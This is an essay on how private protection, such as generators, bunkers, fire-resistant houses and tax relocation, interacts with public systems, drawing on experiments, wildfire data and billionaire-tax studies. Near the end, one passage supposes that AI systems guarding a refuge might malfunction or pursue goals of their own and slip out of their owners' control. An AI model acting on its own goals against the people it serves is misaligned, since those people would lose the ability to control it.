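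The equal groups lost nothing when cooperation collapsed at a price of 45, because four private solutions cost 180, the same as one public solution. Nobody had to trust the others to pay, either. The groups may even have gained, since 93% of their members had protection, while 22% of groups failed when they had to cooperate.

Private protection wastes money when it costs more than an equal share of the public solution. The table shows how much more a group spends if all four members buy private protection instead, and whether a member with 60 units could afford it.

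| Private price | Cost for four members | Extra cost over the public solution | What a member with 60 units would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 300 | 120 | Cannot afford it |
| 65 | 260 | 80 | Cannot afford it |
| 55 | 220 | 40 | 5 |
| 45 | 180 | 0 | 15 |

Inequality can also leave poorer members unable to protect themselves, however well they cooperate. When private protection costs 65 or 75 units, only the two richer members can afford it. If both buy it and contribute nothing to the public solution, the two poorer members have 120 units between them, but the public solution requires 180.

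When private solutions were available, the poorer members put more of their units into the public solution than the richer members did, but still had the highest risk of losing everything they had kept. The richer members also used the private option as leverage, withdrawing support when the poorer members gave less. The poorer members often responded by giving more, especially when they had too few units to protect themselves privately.

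Even when private protection costs 45 units, relying on it can hurt the poorer members of an unequal group. If everyone paid for the public solution in proportion to their wealth, a member with 60 units would pay 30 and keep 30. Buying private protection would leave that member with 15. The group spends the same amount either way, but when members buy their own protection, the rich no longer pay part of the cost for the poor.

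Private protection doesn't explain all of the inequality, though. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game in which players paid into a common fund to prevent a climate catastrophe. Every group succeeded, but the poorest players gave much more than their fair share and inequality still grew.

Gross and colleagues also let groups vote on whether to hand the decision to an outsider. About half of the poorer members (51%) and 37% of the richer ones were in favour, and groups reached the necessary majority only 30% of the time. The outsiders would have chosen public solutions more often and narrowed the gap between rich and poor. Support among the poorer members was surprisingly low given that they stood to gain, but the voters did not know what an outsider would decide.

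### The price of relying on oneself

*Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons* (Gross and De Dreu, 2019) gives a rough estimate of how much cheaper a shared solution has to be before people choose it. In the experiment, the public solution cost 160 points and a private one cost between 40 and 80. When the private solution cost 40 points, the same as an equal share of the public one, 99% of players protected themselves. At 80 points, twice an equal share, 80% solved the problem together, but 15% still chose the private solution.

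On average, groups switched to the public solution only when private protection cost more than 1.7 times an equal share of the public solution. They wasted the most at intermediate prices, where some members paid into the public solution while others bought their own protection.

Suppose a neighbourhood of 1,000 households could buy a shared battery for $2 million, or $2,000 each, while a private battery that does the same job costs $3,000. The ratio of the private cost to an equal share is 1.5. If the households behaved like the players, most would buy their own, and the neighbourhood would spend up to $3 million. Because the players had only a few euros at stake, their choices are a poor guide to the exact ratio at which homeowners would switch between shared and private batteries. A planner can still calculate the ratio, and should expect the most waste where private protection costs somewhat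 more than an equal share but many households can still afford it.

Criticising people who protect themselves privately may backfire. When Gross and De Dreu let players fine one another, groups built the public solution more often. But the most generous players mainly fined those who were protecting themselves, those players fined them back, and the groups ended up poorer overall. Players who spent more on private protection were not especially selfish, since generosity in a separate task did not predict how much they spent on it.

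*The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of a similar game, with 7,504 students. Each group had two members with 120 units and two with 80. The public solution cost 160 units and a private one cost 60, so a private solution again cost 1.5 times an equal share of the public one.

About 61% of groups built the public solution, but in four fifths of those groups at least one member had also bought private protection. The average group kept 86 of its 400 units, while a group that cooperated perfectly would have kept 240.

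Richer players bought private protection almost twice as often as poorer ones (62% against 32%), and more often in all 34 countries. About 16% of the poorer players and 6% of the richer ones ended up with no protection and lost everything. Before the game, players thought on average that the rich should put 43% of their wealth into the public solution, but the rich put in 31%. It made no difference whether the rich had won their wealth in a lottery or earned it by doing well at arithmetic.

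This is strong evidence that the pattern is not limited to Dutch students. But every group in the study could buy private protection, so the study cannot show how much more the players would have cooperated without that option. The main evidence for that comparison is still the much smaller experiment by Gross and colleagues.

Malthouse and colleagues found that each extra unit a group put into the public solution in the first round was associated with 11% higher odds of building it. Groups also did better if more of their members matched what others had given. Cooperative groups may simply give early, so this does not prove that early money causes success. These findings are still a good reason to raise money for a shared project before the richest residents have bought their own equipment, and to offer matching funds that depend on other people paying.

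Groups can also agree to give up the private option. In Gross and Böhm (2020), *Voluntary restrictions on self-reliance increase cooperation and mitigate wealth inequality*, players voted overwhelmingly to abolish private solutions. Cooperation then rose and inequality fell. Support for abolition was weaker when private solutions were cheaper, presumably because people had less to gain from cooperating.

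A government should be very reluctant to copy that ban. In these games the public solution always works once the group has paid for it, so anyone who also buys private protection wastes their money. Real public systems can fail, so much of what counts as waste in the games would be a useful backup in a real blackout. For example, if the grid fails to supply a clinic in one emergency out of ten, and the clinic's generator fails one time in ten for unrelated reasons, the clinic loses power in only one emergency out of a hundred.

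Governments can also make people contribute, which the players could not do. Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, points out that people have to fund many public services through taxes even if they use private alternatives. A family with a generator still has to pay for the fire brigade, but it can vote against a larger fire brigade budget. Finding out whether private buyers do that requires evidence from outside the laboratory.

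### Inverted quarantine

The sociologist Andrew Szasz thinks that buying safety makes people less willing to fight for it politically. In *Shopping Our Way to Safety*, he calls buying safety this way "inverted quarantine". An ordinary quarantine isolates a sick person to protect everyone else, whereas in an inverted one people isolate themselves because the danger has become too big to contain (review in The New Atlantis, 2008). Szasz's examples include the American craze for fallout shelters and the move to the suburbs.

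Szasz is mainly concerned about people who buy organic food or bottled water to avoid pollution. He told his university, UC Santa Cruz (2008), that such products offer little protection but produce a political "anesthesia", in which consumers believe they are safe and stop pressing for rules that would reduce pollution for everyone.

If Szasz is right, a government that tells households to prepare for cyberattacks could weaken public pressure on companies to secure the grid. By his argument, private protection can do political harm even if it barely works, as long as buyers believe in it.

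The evidence on consumers does not support Szasz, however. *Does Changing a Light Bulb Lead to Changing the World?* (Willis and Schor, 2012) used American surveys to compare people's shopping with their political activity. Those who chose products for ethical or environmental reasons were more politically active, even after the study controlled for earlier political involvement. This is an imperfect test of Szasz's idea, because buying fair-trade coffee to help farmers differs from buying a water filter to protect a child, and people who care strongly about a problem may do more of both shopping and politics. But if shopping usually replaced politics, the opposite result would be more likely.

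Private provision can also be a result of poor public services, not just a cause of them. Besley, Hall and Preston (1999), in *The Demand for Private Health Insurance*, found that people in Britain were more likely to have private insurance where long waits for public treatment were more common. A planner who sees many households buying generators should check how often the power fails before blaming them for abandoning the grid.

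There is better evidence that private services increase inequality. Malthouse and colleagues cite research across several countries that links private spending on education and health care to widening income gaps. Inequality is a harm in itself, but it is a different outcome from voters losing interest in public schools or hospitals.

Szasz describes a real possibility, and the laboratory games make it more plausible, but nobody has shown that ordinary preparation for disasters reduces support for public protection. The danger is probably greatest if private protection completely replaces a public service for the people with the most political influence. A week's supply of water and tinned food is not a complete replacement, because its owners still need the water company and the shops.

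### Fire-resistant houses in California

Private protection can also make other people safer. In 1991 a fire in the hills of Oakland, California, killed 25 people and caused $1.5 billion in damage. The state responded during the 1990s by requiring fire-resistant roofs on new houses in many dangerous areas, and in 2008 it added rules for walls, windows, vents and decks. Owners must have these features and pay for them.

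Baylis and Boomhower (2021), in *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, examined how well the rules worked, using records of 55,408 houses in the path of 112 wildfires in California and four other western states. Fires vary greatly in strength from place to place, so they compared houses of different ages on the same street in the same fire.

A house built under the 2008 rules was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a reduction of 40%. In places without fire rules, newer houses showed no clear improvement over older ones, even though public bodies and charities in states other than California urged owners to protect their homes. This suggests that other changes in newer houses, such as better wiring, are not the main reason for the reduction. The researchers had relatively few new houses from places without rules, so they could have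 missed a small improvement there, but they are very unlikely to have missed one as large as California's.

The journal article *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (2026) confirms that the rules protected neighbouring houses as well as the ones they covered. A home's chance of burning down fell by about 2.5 percentage points, or 6%, if a house less than 10 metres away was protected because of the rules. The danger from an unprotected neighbour disappeared at around 30 to 40 metres, roughly the distance within which fire experts expect a burning object to set a house alight. This makes it more likely that the protection itself caused the benefit, because a difference between safe and dangerous neighbourhoods would have shown up at greater distances too.

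Baylis and Boomhower estimate that only about a third of owners would install the protection voluntarily. Some underestimate the danger, and insurers do not always reward precautions with lower premiums. Owners also have no financial reason to consider the losses their neighbours would avoid.

Protecting a house against wildfire costs $15,660 when the house is built, and the protection lasts 40 years. For a house with four close neighbours and a 0.35% chance each year of a serious wildfire, the researchers' loss figures imply savings of about $12,000 on the house itself and another $8,400 across the four houses around it, with later savings counted for less than earlier ones. An owner who considers only their own house would refuse to pay, although the protection saves about $20,400 in total.

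The rules are worth having only where serious fires are likely enough. For a house with no close neighbours, the protection pays for itself only if the yearly chance of a serious fire is at least 0.45%. With four close neighbours, the threshold falls to 0.27%. These figures leave out public savings on firefighting and aid to victims, and the value of security to underinsured families, so the true thresholds are probably lower. Replacing the roof and outer walls of an existing house costs about $63,000 and is worthwhile only in a few extremely dangerous areas.

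That difference in cost matters for AI too, because protection is usually cheaper to build in than to add later. A government that wants firms to limit what their AI agents can do should therefore set the rules before most firms have installed the agents.

Owners may recover some of what they spend. *Wildfire risk and home prices* (2026) estimates that buyers pay a premium for houses built under the California rules, roughly equal to the cost of a basic set of fire protections. Builders therefore have less reason to worry about such rules than they might expect.

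Getting politicians to adopt wildfire building codes is harder. Attempts to pass statewide fire rules in Oregon and Colorado had failed by the time of Baylis and Boomhower's 2021 paper. Montana has a limited code that local governments may adopt but not exceed, according to Headwaters Economics' *Tracking western states diverse approaches to wildfire building codes*.

California's cities could also refuse the state's fire maps, and some did because they worried that an official danger label would lower property values. Many of these cities quietly adopted the same building rules anyway. A state fire official said, "We didn't care if they called it a nuclear-free zone." Planners who meet resistance to a security standard could likewise give up the label as long as the rule is adopted.

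### When protection moves the danger next door

Some precautions protect strangers because criminals can't see who has taken them. LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so stealing any car becomes riskier. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) found that car theft fell sharply in American cities as LoJack spread. They estimated that the owners who paid for it received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

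The same device had a different effect in Mexico, where Ford put it in certain new models in some states and thieves could find out which ones. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that thefts of the protected cars fell by about half. But thefts of the same models rose in neighbouring states where Ford sold them without the device.

Firms face a similar choice in defending their computers. A company that is visibly well protected may send attackers to a weaker one. A fake password that sets off an alarm when someone tries it works more like a hidden transmitter, because attackers have to worry about it at every company. With AI, visible protection may divert fewer attacks, since a criminal with enough AI agents can attack both the well-protected company and the weaker one. The well-protected company also helps its customers and suppliers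 by not passing an infection on to them.

Supplies are different because their effect on others depends on when people buy them. Suppose an outage cuts off the water in a town of 10,000 people, and the authorities can deliver enough for 6,000 each day. If nobody has stored water, 4,000 people go without. If 2,500 people have their own supply and stay out of the queue, the shortfall drops to 1,500. Household kits may therefore help people who don't have them, even though there is little evidence that they help their owners.

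If those 2,500 people instead rush to the shops after the taps run dry, they take bottles that others need that day. Rich countries did the same during the COVID-19 pandemic, buying far more vaccine than they needed while poorer countries waited.

### A test for private measures

Before encouraging or restricting a private measure, planners should ask whether it lowers, raises or doesn't change other people's risk. A measure can affect others directly, as a fire-resistant roof does by making fire less likely to spread to neighbouring houses. It can also change how much help and supplies are left for others, or how much the person taking it pays towards shared systems.

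| Private measure | Other people's risk | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt security updates at a firm with many customers | Lower | Require them, and help small firms with the cost |
| Staying home while infectious | Lower | Provide sick pay |
| Water and food stored before a shock | Lower if relief is scarce, otherwise unchanged | Encourage it, and give supplies to people who can't afford them |
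| An offline copy of family photographs | Unchanged | Leave it to the household |
| Buying large amounts of fuel or masks during a shortage | Higher | Limit how much each customer can buy |
| A petrol generator beside a neighbour's window | Higher, because of carbon monoxide | Enforce safety rules |

People are entitled to protect what they value, so a measure that leaves other people's risk unchanged needs no further justification. The planner has no reason to discourage it just because neighbours do not benefit.

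How private preparation affects the collective effort often depends on the terms on which people buy it. Suppose 10,000 households in a town split $10 million a year in fixed costs for the local grid, paying $1,000 each. If 1,000 of them install solar panels and batteries and disconnect, the other 9,000 have to pay about $1,111 each. If the 1,000 stay connected and keep paying the fixed charge, the others still pay $1,000. In a long blackout, the 1,000 could also let neighbours charge phones and medical equipment.

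Battery owners may not want to share when they don't know how long a blackout will last. *A Friend in Need Is a Friend Indeed* examines people's willingness to share home-made electricity in a long outage. It discusses this kind of choice as a social dilemma, in which each household does better by keeping its power but everyone does worse if all do. A town could settle this in advance by subsidising batteries only for owners who keep paying the fixed charge and agree to supply a set amount of power to people who need it for medical equipment.

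## Whether the wealthy will leave, and what it would cost

If a town's richest households disconnect from its grid, the town loses both their fixed charges and the customers most likely to complain to the mayor when the power fails. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice.

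Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even after lorries took much of their business. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries first. The railways could also count on public money, so losing fares put little pressure on them to improve. He feared that state schools would decline the same way if the most demanding parents moved their children to private ones.

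Exit doesn't always weaken voice. In 1989, East Germans who fled through Hungary encouraged those at home to protest, and Hirschman later wrote that exit and voice had worked together there. A billionaire can also move to another state and keep funding political campaigns in the old one.

The cost to those who stay depends on the form of exit.

| Form of exit | Example | What those who stay lose |
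|---|---|---|
| Physical refuge | A bunker, or a house in New Zealand | Little, unless the owner goes there in a crisis |
| Tax residence | Moving from California to Florida | Tax revenue |
| Private services | A private school, clinic or fire crew | Demanding users, and staff who take the private jobs |
| Political support | Opposing taxes for services one no longer uses | Votes and campaign money for public systems |

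People can leave in just one of these ways or combine several. The evidence is strongest for tax residence and weakest for political support, where it still comes mainly from laboratory games.

### Bunkers and houses in New Zealand

The best-known figure on refuges comes from Evan Osnos's *Doomsday Prep for the Super-Rich* (The New Yorker, January 2017). In it, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some kind of "apocalypse insurance", such as a bunker or a holiday home. His guess was not based on a survey, and it may include many houses that their owners would have bought anyway, since he acknowledged that fear mixes with the ordinary wish for a holiday home.

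Some refuges are well documented. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 after spending only 12 days in the country, and later bought a large estate there. In 2023, Wired reported, based on planning documents, that Mark Zuckerberg's compound in Hawaii would have a roughly 5,000-square-foot underground shelter with its own energy and food supplies. Zuckerberg has played it down as something like a basement. In Kansas, a developer turned a former missile silo into luxury survival flats.

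The evidence for secret bunkers is much weaker. In 2018, a Texas manufacturer told Bloomberg that seven Silicon Valley entrepreneurs had bought its bunkers and put them in New Zealand. The company stood to benefit from the story and didn't name the buyers.

Planners need not worry much about refuges themselves. Someone who owns a bunker and still pays taxes at home has prepared without leaving. As with generators, nobody has shown that owning a refuge weakens support for public services.

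### How many people move for lower taxes

Americans with very high incomes rarely move to another state. The Tax Policy Center's *Do High State Taxes Drive Away Millionaires* summarises a study in which Cristobal Young, Charles Varner and two US Treasury economists examined 13 years of tax returns. In a typical year, about 12,000 of the roughly 500,000 households with incomes of at least $1 million, or 2.4%, moved to another state. Young writes in Vital City, an urban policy journal, that about 4.5% of people earning less than $10,000 did.

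Of the millionaires who moved, 47% went to a state with lower income taxes and 32% to a state with higher ones. Young treats the 15-point gap as a rough measure of moves made for tax reasons, which equals about 0.3% of all millionaires a year. Even if none of them returned and nobody replaced them, a state would lose about 3% of its millionaires in a decade.

These figures describe responses to existing tax differences. A new tax could cause a bigger reaction, but New Jersey's did not. The state raised its top rate by 2.4 percentage points in 2004, and *Millionaire Migration and the Taxation of Top Incomes* (Young, 2026) estimates that one millionaire in 2,000 left because of it. The tax brought in about $1 billion a year.

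A larger test came with the 2017 federal tax reform, which capped the deduction for state and local taxes. For most people with million-dollar incomes, the reform raised taxes in high-tax states and cut them elsewhere. Young and Lurie (2022), in *Taxing the Rich*, followed about 450,000 such taxpayers a year and found that they were no more likely to move than before. Those who did move chose low-tax states slightly more often, which reduced the number of millionaires in states like California and New York by about half a percent.

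Young and Lurie think personal ties keep the rich from moving. Many top earners are in the middle of their careers, with clients, colleagues and school-age children they can't easily take along. Only a small minority with few such ties moved often. This fits what happened during the pandemic, when offices and schools closed and more millionaires left high-tax states. Young says their migration had largely returned to normal by 2023. The Fiscal Policy Institute (2025), which campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, reports that New Yorkers earning more than $5 million returned to their earlier rate of leaving faster than any other group.

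The evidence on American income taxes is strong, but it may not apply to the people who would own most of the gains from AI. A founder with $50 billion in shares can live almost anywhere, unlike a surgeon, who has to live near a hospital. Other groups have reacted to taxes much more strongly. *Taxation and Migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020) surveys the research and reports estimates from zero to very large, depending on the country, the data and the tax.

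Taxes on wealth are a closer match. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025) found that Sweden's unexpected repeal of its wealth tax reduced the rate at which wealthy people left the country by 30%. The paper estimates that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point lowers the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run. Two Danish reforms gave similar results.

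Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that migration costs the government 22 cents of each extra dollar that a wealth tax would otherwise raise. Other responses by the rich, such as saving less or hiding assets, cost it 54 cents. If the two losses add up, the government keeps 24 cents, and stopping everyone from leaving would recover less than a third of the lost revenue.

Norway fared worse. In 2022, the government raised the top wealth tax rate from 0.85% to 1.1% and increased taxes on dividends. *Curbing Tax Flight* (Blandhol, 2025) compared households worth more than 100 million kroner, about $10 million, with moderately wealthy ones whose tax bills hardly changed. The yearly share of the richer group that left the country rose from 0.2% to more than 2%. Blandhol's model implies that wealth tax revenue would fall by more than 80% in the long run, mostly because of departures.

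That forecast is uncertain because her data end in 2022. The households that left that year had paid only about 2.3% of all wealth tax in 2021. The 80% figure therefore depends on many more people following them, and some of those who left in 2022 may just have moved earlier than they had planned.

Moving within a country is easier than moving abroad. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* found that cutting a Swiss wealth tax by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years. In two cantons, about a quarter of the effect came from people moving. That suggests a gain of roughly 10% from migration, several times the Swedish estimate. An American state that taxes wealth resembles a Swiss canton in that its residents can leave without learning a new language or changing passports.

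### California's billionaire tax

California came close to testing whether the wealthy will leave. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of every billionaire living in the state on January 1, 2026, mostly to fund health care. The plan caused alarm in November 2025, when billionaires still had a few weeks to leave.

Six of California's 214 billionaires reportedly left as the state considered a wealth tax (Munis, 2026, *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*). They were less than 3% of the group but would have paid $27 billion of the roughly $100 billion that supporters expected the tax to raise. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, accounted for about $25 billion of the $27 billion. Not everyone left because of the tax. A representative of Steven Spielberg said the director had long planned to move closer to his family.

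Leaving California cost Larry Page far less than the tax would have. *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California* (Lake, 2026) reports that he bought two Miami estates for $173 million, a little over 1% of the tax he would have owed based on his fortune in October. But Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said he was "perfectly fine" with the tax. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the defence company Anduril, opposed it but stayed in California to fight for the state, according to *As Sergey Brin, Larry Page and the ultra-rich flee California* (Burleigh, 2026).

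Brin used both exit and voice, buying a home on the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe and spending $102 million on the campaign against California's billionaire tax (Wallace, *Sergey Brin’s $102 million helped sink California’s billionaire tax*, 2026). Billionaires together spent $378 million against the tax, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax*, 2026). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets and can be undone only by another public vote (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026).

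Hirschman worried that when an institution's most influential critics left, it would lose their criticism. California lost two of its richest residents as taxpayers, but at least one of them kept his influence over its laws.

Money may not have decided the vote, since Governor Gavin Newsom and several groups that usually support higher taxes also opposed the measure. Californians were still willing to tax the rich. On the same day, they extended higher tax rates on incomes above $371,000, and voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million.

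Economists never agreed on how much Proposition 40 would raise. Croucher (2026), in *California’s Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox*, sets out three estimates:

| Source | One-time revenue | Later loss of income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Emmanuel Saez, who advised on the tax, and co-authors | About $100 billion | Minor |
| California's Legislative Analyst | Tens of billions | Possibly up to $1 billion a year |
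| Joshua Rauh and Benjamin Jaros, Hoover Institution | About $30 billion | Enough for a net loss of $38.9 billion |

The pessimistic estimate implies that the state would lose income tax with a present value of about $69 billion. With a 3% discount rate and no growth in incomes, that equals a permanent loss of $2.1 billion a year. According to Saez and colleagues, the state collected an average of roughly $3.2 billion a year in income tax from all its billionaires between 2023 and 2025. It would have to lose around two thirds of that permanently, which seems like a lot, although a smaller share would produce the same total loss if the billionaires' incomes kept growing quickly.

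Anyone who left the state after the January 1 cut-off would still have owed the one-time tax. Fortune reports that the billionaires paid $4.1 billion in income tax in the latest year. If all of those still in the state had paid the one-time tax and then left for good, revenue of $30 billion would have covered the lost income tax for about seven years, and $100 billion for about 24.

A fall in share prices is a bigger danger to California's budget than the departure of its billionaires. The state's budget office warns that a sustained fall of more than 20% could leave revenue up to $20 billion below forecast, according to Croucher. That is about six times what the billionaires pay in income tax each year. A state that relies on taxing gains from AI shares needs a reserve for bad years even if every billionaire stays.

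### When a tax on the rich stops paying

Suppose a region raises $4 billion a year from its richest taxpayers and adds a levy meant to bring in $1 billion more. If a share x of that tax base leaves, the region collects (4 + 1) × (1 − x) billion dollars. It gains nothing only if this falls to the original $4 billion, which happens when x is 20%. In general:

*break-even share = new revenue / (old revenue + new revenue)*

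| Share of the tax base that leaves | Revenue | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 billion | +$1 billion |
| 2% | $4.9 billion | +$0.9 billion |
| 10% | $4.5 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| 20% | $4 billion | 0 |
| 27% | $3.65 billion | −$0.35 billion |

By this calculation, departures like those after New Jersey's tax would hardly matter. But the 20% is a share of money, not people. If the region's tax base were as concentrated as California's, six departures could remove 27% of it and turn the expected gain into a loss. Before setting a rate, a finance ministry should therefore find out how much of the revenue would come from its ten largest taxpayers.

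This calculation leaves out the effect on jobs. If the region loses another 25 cents in taxes from employees and suppliers for every dollar of tax that leaves, the break-even share falls to 16%. Jakobsen and colleagues found that when a Swedish business owner left, employment in the owner's firms fell by a third. But other Swedish firms took over 45% of the businesses that closed, and most of the employees suffered little lasting harm.

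Investment can fall too, although the Swedish estimate is only 0.07% for each percentage point of wealth tax. The people who stay may also reduce their taxable income or wealth. If they reduce it by 10%, the region breaks even when only 11% of the base leaves.

If the levy drives away 3% of the tax base every year and nothing replaces it, revenue drops below the original $4 billion in the eighth year. But a growing economy also produces new rich people, who could make up for the departures. The calculation also leaves out what the region buys with the money, and good schools or a reliable grid may persuade some people to stay.

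### Leaving the city in 2020

In an epidemic, people who leave can hurt others even if they keep paying tax at home. The economists Joshua Coven, Arpit Gupta and Iris Yao tracked departures from New York City in the spring of 2020. Gupta reports in arpitrage's *Escape from New York* that more than half the residents of some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods in downtown Manhattan left. About 15% of Manhattan's population had left by mid-April. Those who left tended to be richer, whiter and younger, while many essential workers had to stay.

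Infections then grew faster in the places that received more New Yorkers. Those places might have had more cases anyway. To isolate the effect of the arrivals, the researchers used Facebook friendships to predict where New Yorkers would go, without looking at local infections. This worked because New Yorkers tended to go where they had friends and family. The researchers concluded that the arrivals spread the disease.

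The gap between places with many and few arrivals narrowed over time, so some of these infections might have happened later even without the arrivals. Even a delay can save lives, because doctors learn how to treat a new disease. Rural areas may also have too few hospital beds for a sudden wave of patients.

The scale varied a great deal. *Socioeconomic disparities in mobility behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic in developing countries* used mobile phone data from 30 cities and found that a net 0.6% of users moved to rural areas in the first three months. Wealthier neighbourhoods again lost proportionally more people. In the United States, dense neighbourhoods shrank partly because residents left and partly because many people who would normally have moved in stayed away, according to the Cleveland Fed (2021).

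A house in the country can be sensible private preparation for the family that leaves, since it means fewer contacts and perhaps a garden. The family could reduce the danger to others by going before it has been exposed to infection, taking its own supplies and avoiding company for the first days. Gupta suggests testing people on arrival. *Using postal change-of-address data to predict second waves in infections* describes how health officials could use address changes to decide where to send tests and staff next. Many households that left New York, for example, moved to nearby counties.

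An AI-aided epidemic might be deadlier than COVID-19, in which case people would flee faster and each infected traveller would be more dangerous. Towns with many second homes should plan for more patients than they would expect from their official population.

### Can the rich manage alone?

A house in the country served as a refuge in 2020 because the shops, power and hospitals around it kept running. In a much worse disaster, the owner would have to do without them.

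In *Survival of the Richest*, a 2018 essay that he later expanded into a book, the writer Douglas Rushkoff describes five wealthy men who paid him to talk about the future of technology but mostly wanted to discuss surviving a collapse. One asked how he could keep control of his guards once money was worthless. The men considered locking up the food with a code only they knew, making guards wear disciplinary collars, or using robots instead. Rushkoff advised them to treat their guards well now. The question about the guards is a good one, although Rushkoff does not name the men, so nobody can check the story, and five people are too few to represent the rich.

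Keeping two guards on duty around the clock takes nine people if each works 40 hours a week. If the owner also hires a doctor and an engineer, and each of the 11 employees brings two relatives, the refuge has to support 33 people besides the owner's family. Osnos reports a similar objection to escape by private plane, since the pilot and the mechanics would want to bring their families too. A refuge with 33 additional residents is a small community, and its members need reasons to cooperate.

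They would also need insulin, filters and spare parts, which no household can make. A large stockpile would only delay the problem, because medicines expire and machines break.

The owner depends on the law. When New Zealand closed its border in March 2020, foreigners who owned houses there but had no right to live in the country generally could not enter. Thiel had citizenship, but in 2022 local planners refused permission for the lodge he wanted to build. If the courts stopped working, a title deed would give the owner even less protection, because neighbours or guards could take the house.

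Money is the last weak point. Shares are a claim on future profits, so they buy nothing if the companies stop trading or the share registers fail. Gold might hold its value better, but only if someone nearby has food to sell.

Exit for tax purposes, by contrast, works well because the person who leaves swaps one set of public systems for another. In Miami, Page still had courts, police and roads, and Florida charges no income tax. Governments should therefore expect this kind of exit most often, but it would be of little use if a shock hit the whole country.

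### If AI replaces the guards

AI could weaken this dependence. Robots might guard the refuge, repair the generator and grow food, and unlike human staff, they would not bring families. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that governments and companies have served ordinary people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people lose the power to object by striking or refusing to serve.

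*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares control of AI to a country's reliance on oil. A government funded by oil rather than taxes can neglect schools and still stay rich. Drago and Laine fear that whoever controls AI could neglect other people in the same way, because their income would no longer depend on those people being healthy, educated or employed.

If this is right, workers lose power in both of Hirschman's categories, exit and voice. Workers today can threaten to leave an employer, which gives their complaints some force. People whose labour nobody needs cannot make that threat. The owners, meanwhile, could leave without losing any labour they need.

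AI depends on many people cooperating to build and maintain chip factories, power stations and cables. A billionaire with robots in a bunker would still need replacement chips, so full independence would require automating a whole supply chain. Data centres also cannot be moved to another state overnight, so governments would still have something to tax if the owners left.

The comparison with oil has exceptions too. Norway became rich from oil without neglecting its citizens, and it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Its example is encouraging for countries that write their rules early, but less so for those that start with weak institutions.

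Replacing human guards with AI systems may not ensure obedience. An AI system might malfunction, follow its developer's instructions or pursue goals of its own, so an owner could not be sure that it would obey either. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even the powerful could eventually lose control in this way. If so, the rich have a selfish reason to support public safety rules.

These replies show that independence is far off for any single household, but they apply less well to a large company or a government that controls much of the supply chain. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how quickly dependence will fall, so it makes sense to settle taxes and public ownership while workers and voters still have bargaining power.

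### Exit taxes, common rules and services worth keeping

The simplest remedy is to charge people for leaving. In Blandhol's model, an exit tax of 1% of the value of an owner's firm reduces departures, especially among the most productive owners. With the exit tax in place, the wealth tax slightly raises national output instead of lowering it by 1.3%.

It is surprising that a 1% exit tax would have such a large effect, because the owner of a firm worth $100 million would pay $1 million once to escape a wealth tax of up to $1.1 million a year, and would recover the charge within about a year. The result comes from a model, not from an exit tax that Norway tried, so a government should not assume that 1% would be enough.

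California's cut-off date worked like an exit tax on anyone who left after it, but the plan became public beforehand and the largest payers left before the date. A government could avoid this by making the day it announces the tax the cut-off date. Courts might reject an earlier cut-off, and opponents of Proposition 40 drafted measures to ban retroactive taxes.

A tax that covers a larger area is harder to avoid by moving. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and rich people who give up their citizenship generally owe tax on their gains as if they had sold all their assets. Page could not have avoided a federal version of Proposition 40 by moving to Miami. The transfers from AI owners discussed earlier would therefore work better as a national tax than as a state one.

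States can also act together, but each has a reason to stay out and attract the others' taxpayers. Young points out that this race to the bottom has not happened with income taxes. After New Jersey taxed its millionaires, New York, Connecticut and other states followed. This precedent is less reassuring for wealth taxes, because a handful of people pay most of the tax and one low-tax state could take them all in.

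Another approach is to make public services good enough that well-off people want to use them. Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued in *The Paradox of Redistribution* (1998) that countries with benefits for everyone reduced inequality more than those that aimed benefits at the poor, partly because the middle class supported the larger budgets. Later studies found a weaker link between universal benefits and lower inequality. Universal services also cost more than targeted ones because they serve people who could pay for their own.

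Public services are unlikely to win back billionaires, who will always be able to hire their own doctors. But California has only 214 billionaires, a tiny share of its voters. Lawyers, engineers and managers are far more numerous, and they know how to complain effectively when a hospital's backup generator fails its test. Keeping these professionals as users of public services would preserve much of the voice that Hirschman thought institutions needed.

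### The right to leave

Any barrier to exit needs limits, because leaving is sometimes the only protection people have. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. The possibility of losing residents also discourages governments from wasting money or abusing power. If a government used AI to watch and punish its critics, a second passport and savings abroad could be the most valuable private preparation a family had made.

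A worse government can also inherit and abuse an exit tax that a democratic government designed for billionaires. Germany introduced an exit tax in 1931 to stop money from leaving during a financial crisis, and the Nazis later used it to strip Jewish refugees of their property.

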